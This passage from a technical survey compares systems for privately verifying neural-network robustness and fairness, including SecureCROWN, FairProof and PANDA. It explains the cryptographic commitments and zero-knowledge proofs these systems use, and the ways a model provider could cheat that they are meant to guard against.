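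The security proof does not rule this out, because a semi-honest hospital may choose any input and learns only the output it is entitled to. The company can't filter out suspicious queries, since it sees neither the scan nor the radius, but it can limit how many queries it answers. Another sign test at the end could replace the exact bound with a yes or no, which would leak much less. The hospital could then no longer apply its own safety threshold, so the protocol would have to include one.

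### Networks beyond the current implementation

SecureCROWN handles only fully connected ReLU networks, but some extensions are simple. The company can merge batch normalisation, a rescaling step whose parameters are fixed after training, into the neighbouring weights before sharing them. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, need only additions.

Convolutions are linear too, but they apply a few weights at many positions. The ordinary matrix for one layer of a small ResNet-18 can have 65,536 rows and as many columns, with zeros in most entries. SecureCROWN would treat every zero as a secret number, and Song and colleagues estimate that verification would require terabytes of communication. A practical version would have to use the repeated structure, as some private inference systems already do.

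The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent would need new branch-free formulas for their bounding lines. For the attention layers in language models, even unencrypted verifiers lack tight bounds that scale well.

### Tying the certificate to a model

A company could have SecureCROWN verify a very robust network while selling customers a different one that is more accurate but fragile. Protection against malicious parties does not prevent this, because the tags only ensure that a party computes correctly with the numbers it entered at the start.

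The company can fix the weights in advance by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the weights and some random data. The string reveals nothing about the weights (hiding), and the company cannot later find other weights that match it (binding). A simple commitment is a cryptographic hash of the weights and a long random number.

The company must then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the committed weights have a property without revealing the weights. In such a proof, a prover convinces a verifier that it knows secret data satisfying a public statement. An honest prover succeeds, a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of success, and the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Here the statement would be that the weights behind a published commitment give a positive lower bound on the margin.

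*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury et al., 2024) uses this approach to certify individual fairness. Under its definition, a decision must not depend on sensitive attributes such as race or gender for anyone whose other data is within a given distance of the customer's. With the sensitive attributes fixed, this is ordinary local robustness in l2 distance. The algorithm therefore certifies a robustness radius for every combination of sensitive values and reports the smallest.

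The algorithm relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into regions in which it is linear. Starting from the region that contains the input, it repeatedly crosses the nearest uncrossed border until the nearest one is a decision boundary. In the running example, it first crosses the line x1 = x2, which is 0.14 away from x0. The decision boundary x2 = 0 is then 0.4 away, nearer than the next border at 0.42, so the certified l2 radius is 0.4. To keep the proof short, the algorithm measures the distance to the whole line or plane that contains each border, which can only make the radius smaller.

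The company proves facts only about the regions the search visited. On a German credit dataset, this took 1.17 minutes per customer on average and produced a 43.5 KB certificate. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and the company has to list them all in a preparation phase.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of linear bounds

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) avoids this growth by proving linear bounds instead. In its system, PANDA, the company runs bound propagation on its own computer, commits to the weights and every intermediate result, and proves that each step follows from the previous ones. The input, the radius and the architecture are public.

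SecureCROWN has to divide to find the slope of a chord, but PANDA only has to check that a proposed line is valid. In the running example, the company proposes the upper line 0.25·z + 0.15 for the second neuron. The proof shows that this line equals the ReLU at both ends, 0 at z = −0.6 and 0.2 at z = 0.2, without revealing any of these numbers. For the lower line, it shows that the intercept is zero and that the slope a satisfies a·(a − 1) = 0, so a is 0 or 1.

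For S-shaped activations such as the sigmoid, a line that is valid at both ends could still cross the curve in between. As with SLiR, it is enough to check the ends and the points where the curve has the same slope as the line. There are at most two such points, one on each side of zero, so PANDA needs only four checks. For an upper line h, the point on the right, z2, matters only if it lies inside the interval, but saying whether it does would reveal something about the secret limits. PANDA therefore proves that

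(u − z2)·(h(z2) − σ(z2)) ≥ 0.

If z2 is below u, the first factor is positive, so the line must be at or above the curve at z2. If z2 is above u, the condition is stricter than necessary, but Zhong and colleagues prove that the lines their algorithm chooses always meet it.

For a digit classifier with 2.9 million parameters and three hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs, generating a proof took 226 seconds on one processor core. The proof was 17 MB and took less than 10 seconds to check. With sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent activations, generating the proof took about 330 seconds. Computing the same bounds without a proof takes less than half a second.

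Zhong and colleagues also tested Yadav and colleagues' method, after rewriting its unpublished preparation phase. Preparation took 32 minutes on a digit classifier with a single hidden layer of 20 neurons. They then attempted five proofs, of which four took more than an hour and one ran out of memory at 512 GB. Both systems worked on a tiny network for census records. PANDA took 35 seconds to produce the proof and the other method took 66, but PANDA's proof was about 200 times larger.

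One important gap in PANDA's results is that the tested code uses versions of the cryptographic protocols without the zero-knowledge property, so it does not hide the weights. Zhong and colleagues expect the zero-knowledge versions to slow proofs by only a small constant factor.

The second is soundness. A proof shows that the company carried out the rounded integer calculation correctly, but nobody has proved that this calculation gives valid bounds, even for the quantised network. PANDA's bounds differed from the unrounded ones by up to 6% on the digit classifiers and by almost 13% on the census network, which used only 8 bits. PANDA certified every image that the ordinary algorithm had certified, but Zhong and colleagues tested no others, so their experiment could reveal missed certificates but not false ones. Song and colleagues' comparison is more informative here because it included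 images that the ordinary algorithm could not certify.

Azkaban, another system from 2026, proves zonotope bounds in zero knowledge. According to Zhong and colleagues, it adds an interval analysis that guarantees soundness despite rounding, but its proofs are slower to generate and much larger. They suggest adapting the interval analysis to PANDA.

### Whether SecureCROWN was the first

Yadav and colleagues certified local robustness in 2024 while keeping the weights secret, although they presented it as fairness. Song and colleagues' description of SecureCROWN as the first framework for privacy-preserving robustness verification is therefore too broad if taken literally. *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness*, a 2025 Emory University thesis, builds on Yadav and colleagues' work and uses random sampling to avoid the computation that exact verification requires.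 Its experiments used synthetic networks. Even when sampling shows that failures are rare, an adversarial input may still exist.

Neither of these hides the input from the company. Phoenix hid both the input and the weights in 2022, but its certificates are only statistical. SecureCROWN appears to be the first system to compute deterministic robustness bounds for a network while hiding both. PANDA and Azkaban appeared at about the same time and hide only the weights.

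| System | Input | Weights | Protection if the company cheats | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureCROWN | Hidden from the company | Hidden from the hospital | None | 0.94 million weights |
| FairProof | Known to the company | Hidden | Proof about committed weights | About 100 parameters |
| PANDA | Public | Hidden in the design, but not in the tested code | Proof about committed weights | 2.9 million parameters |

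*FairZK* (2025) reports a zero-knowledge fairness proof for a much larger model (47 million parameters) in 343 seconds. The proof uses only the weights and aggregate information about the data, so it does not certify individual inputs. One of its components proves the spectral norm of a weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. For a ReLU network, the product of these norms over all layers bounds how fast the logits can change, so the same component could support a robustness certificate that needs no secret input. Such bounds are usually very loose in deep networks.

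### From a committed model to a private prediction

A proof about committed weights helps a customer only if the company uses those weights for the customer's predictions. Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that it does. In *TeleSparse* (2025), for example, the company proves that an output came from running its secret weights on a given input. The architecture is public in *TeleSparse*, as it is in the robustness systems. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) have begun to hide the architecture of convolutional networks too.

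The exact statement being proved matters. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines the assumptions behind such certificates. One system it covers is zkCNN, which proves both individual predictions and overall accuracy. For predictions, zkCNN's designers define soundness clearly: a company cannot get a proof accepted if the committed model gives a different answer. They give no security definition for the accuracy proof, so it is not fully clear what that proof guarantees.

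The company should commit to its model before the customer chooses which inputs to check. If it knows those inputs beforehand, it can train a model to be robust on them in particular. It could also publish certificates only for inputs where the model does well, a risk that Zhong and colleagues point out.

To keep the scan secret as well, the hospital and the company would have to combine these techniques. The company would publish a commitment to its weights, enter them into a malicious-secure version of SecureCROWN, and prove in zero knowledge that its shares match the commitment. It would then have to prove that each private prediction uses the same weights. The commitment would also need to cover the network that runs under encryption, including its rounded weights and any polynomial activations. No published system seems to do all of this.
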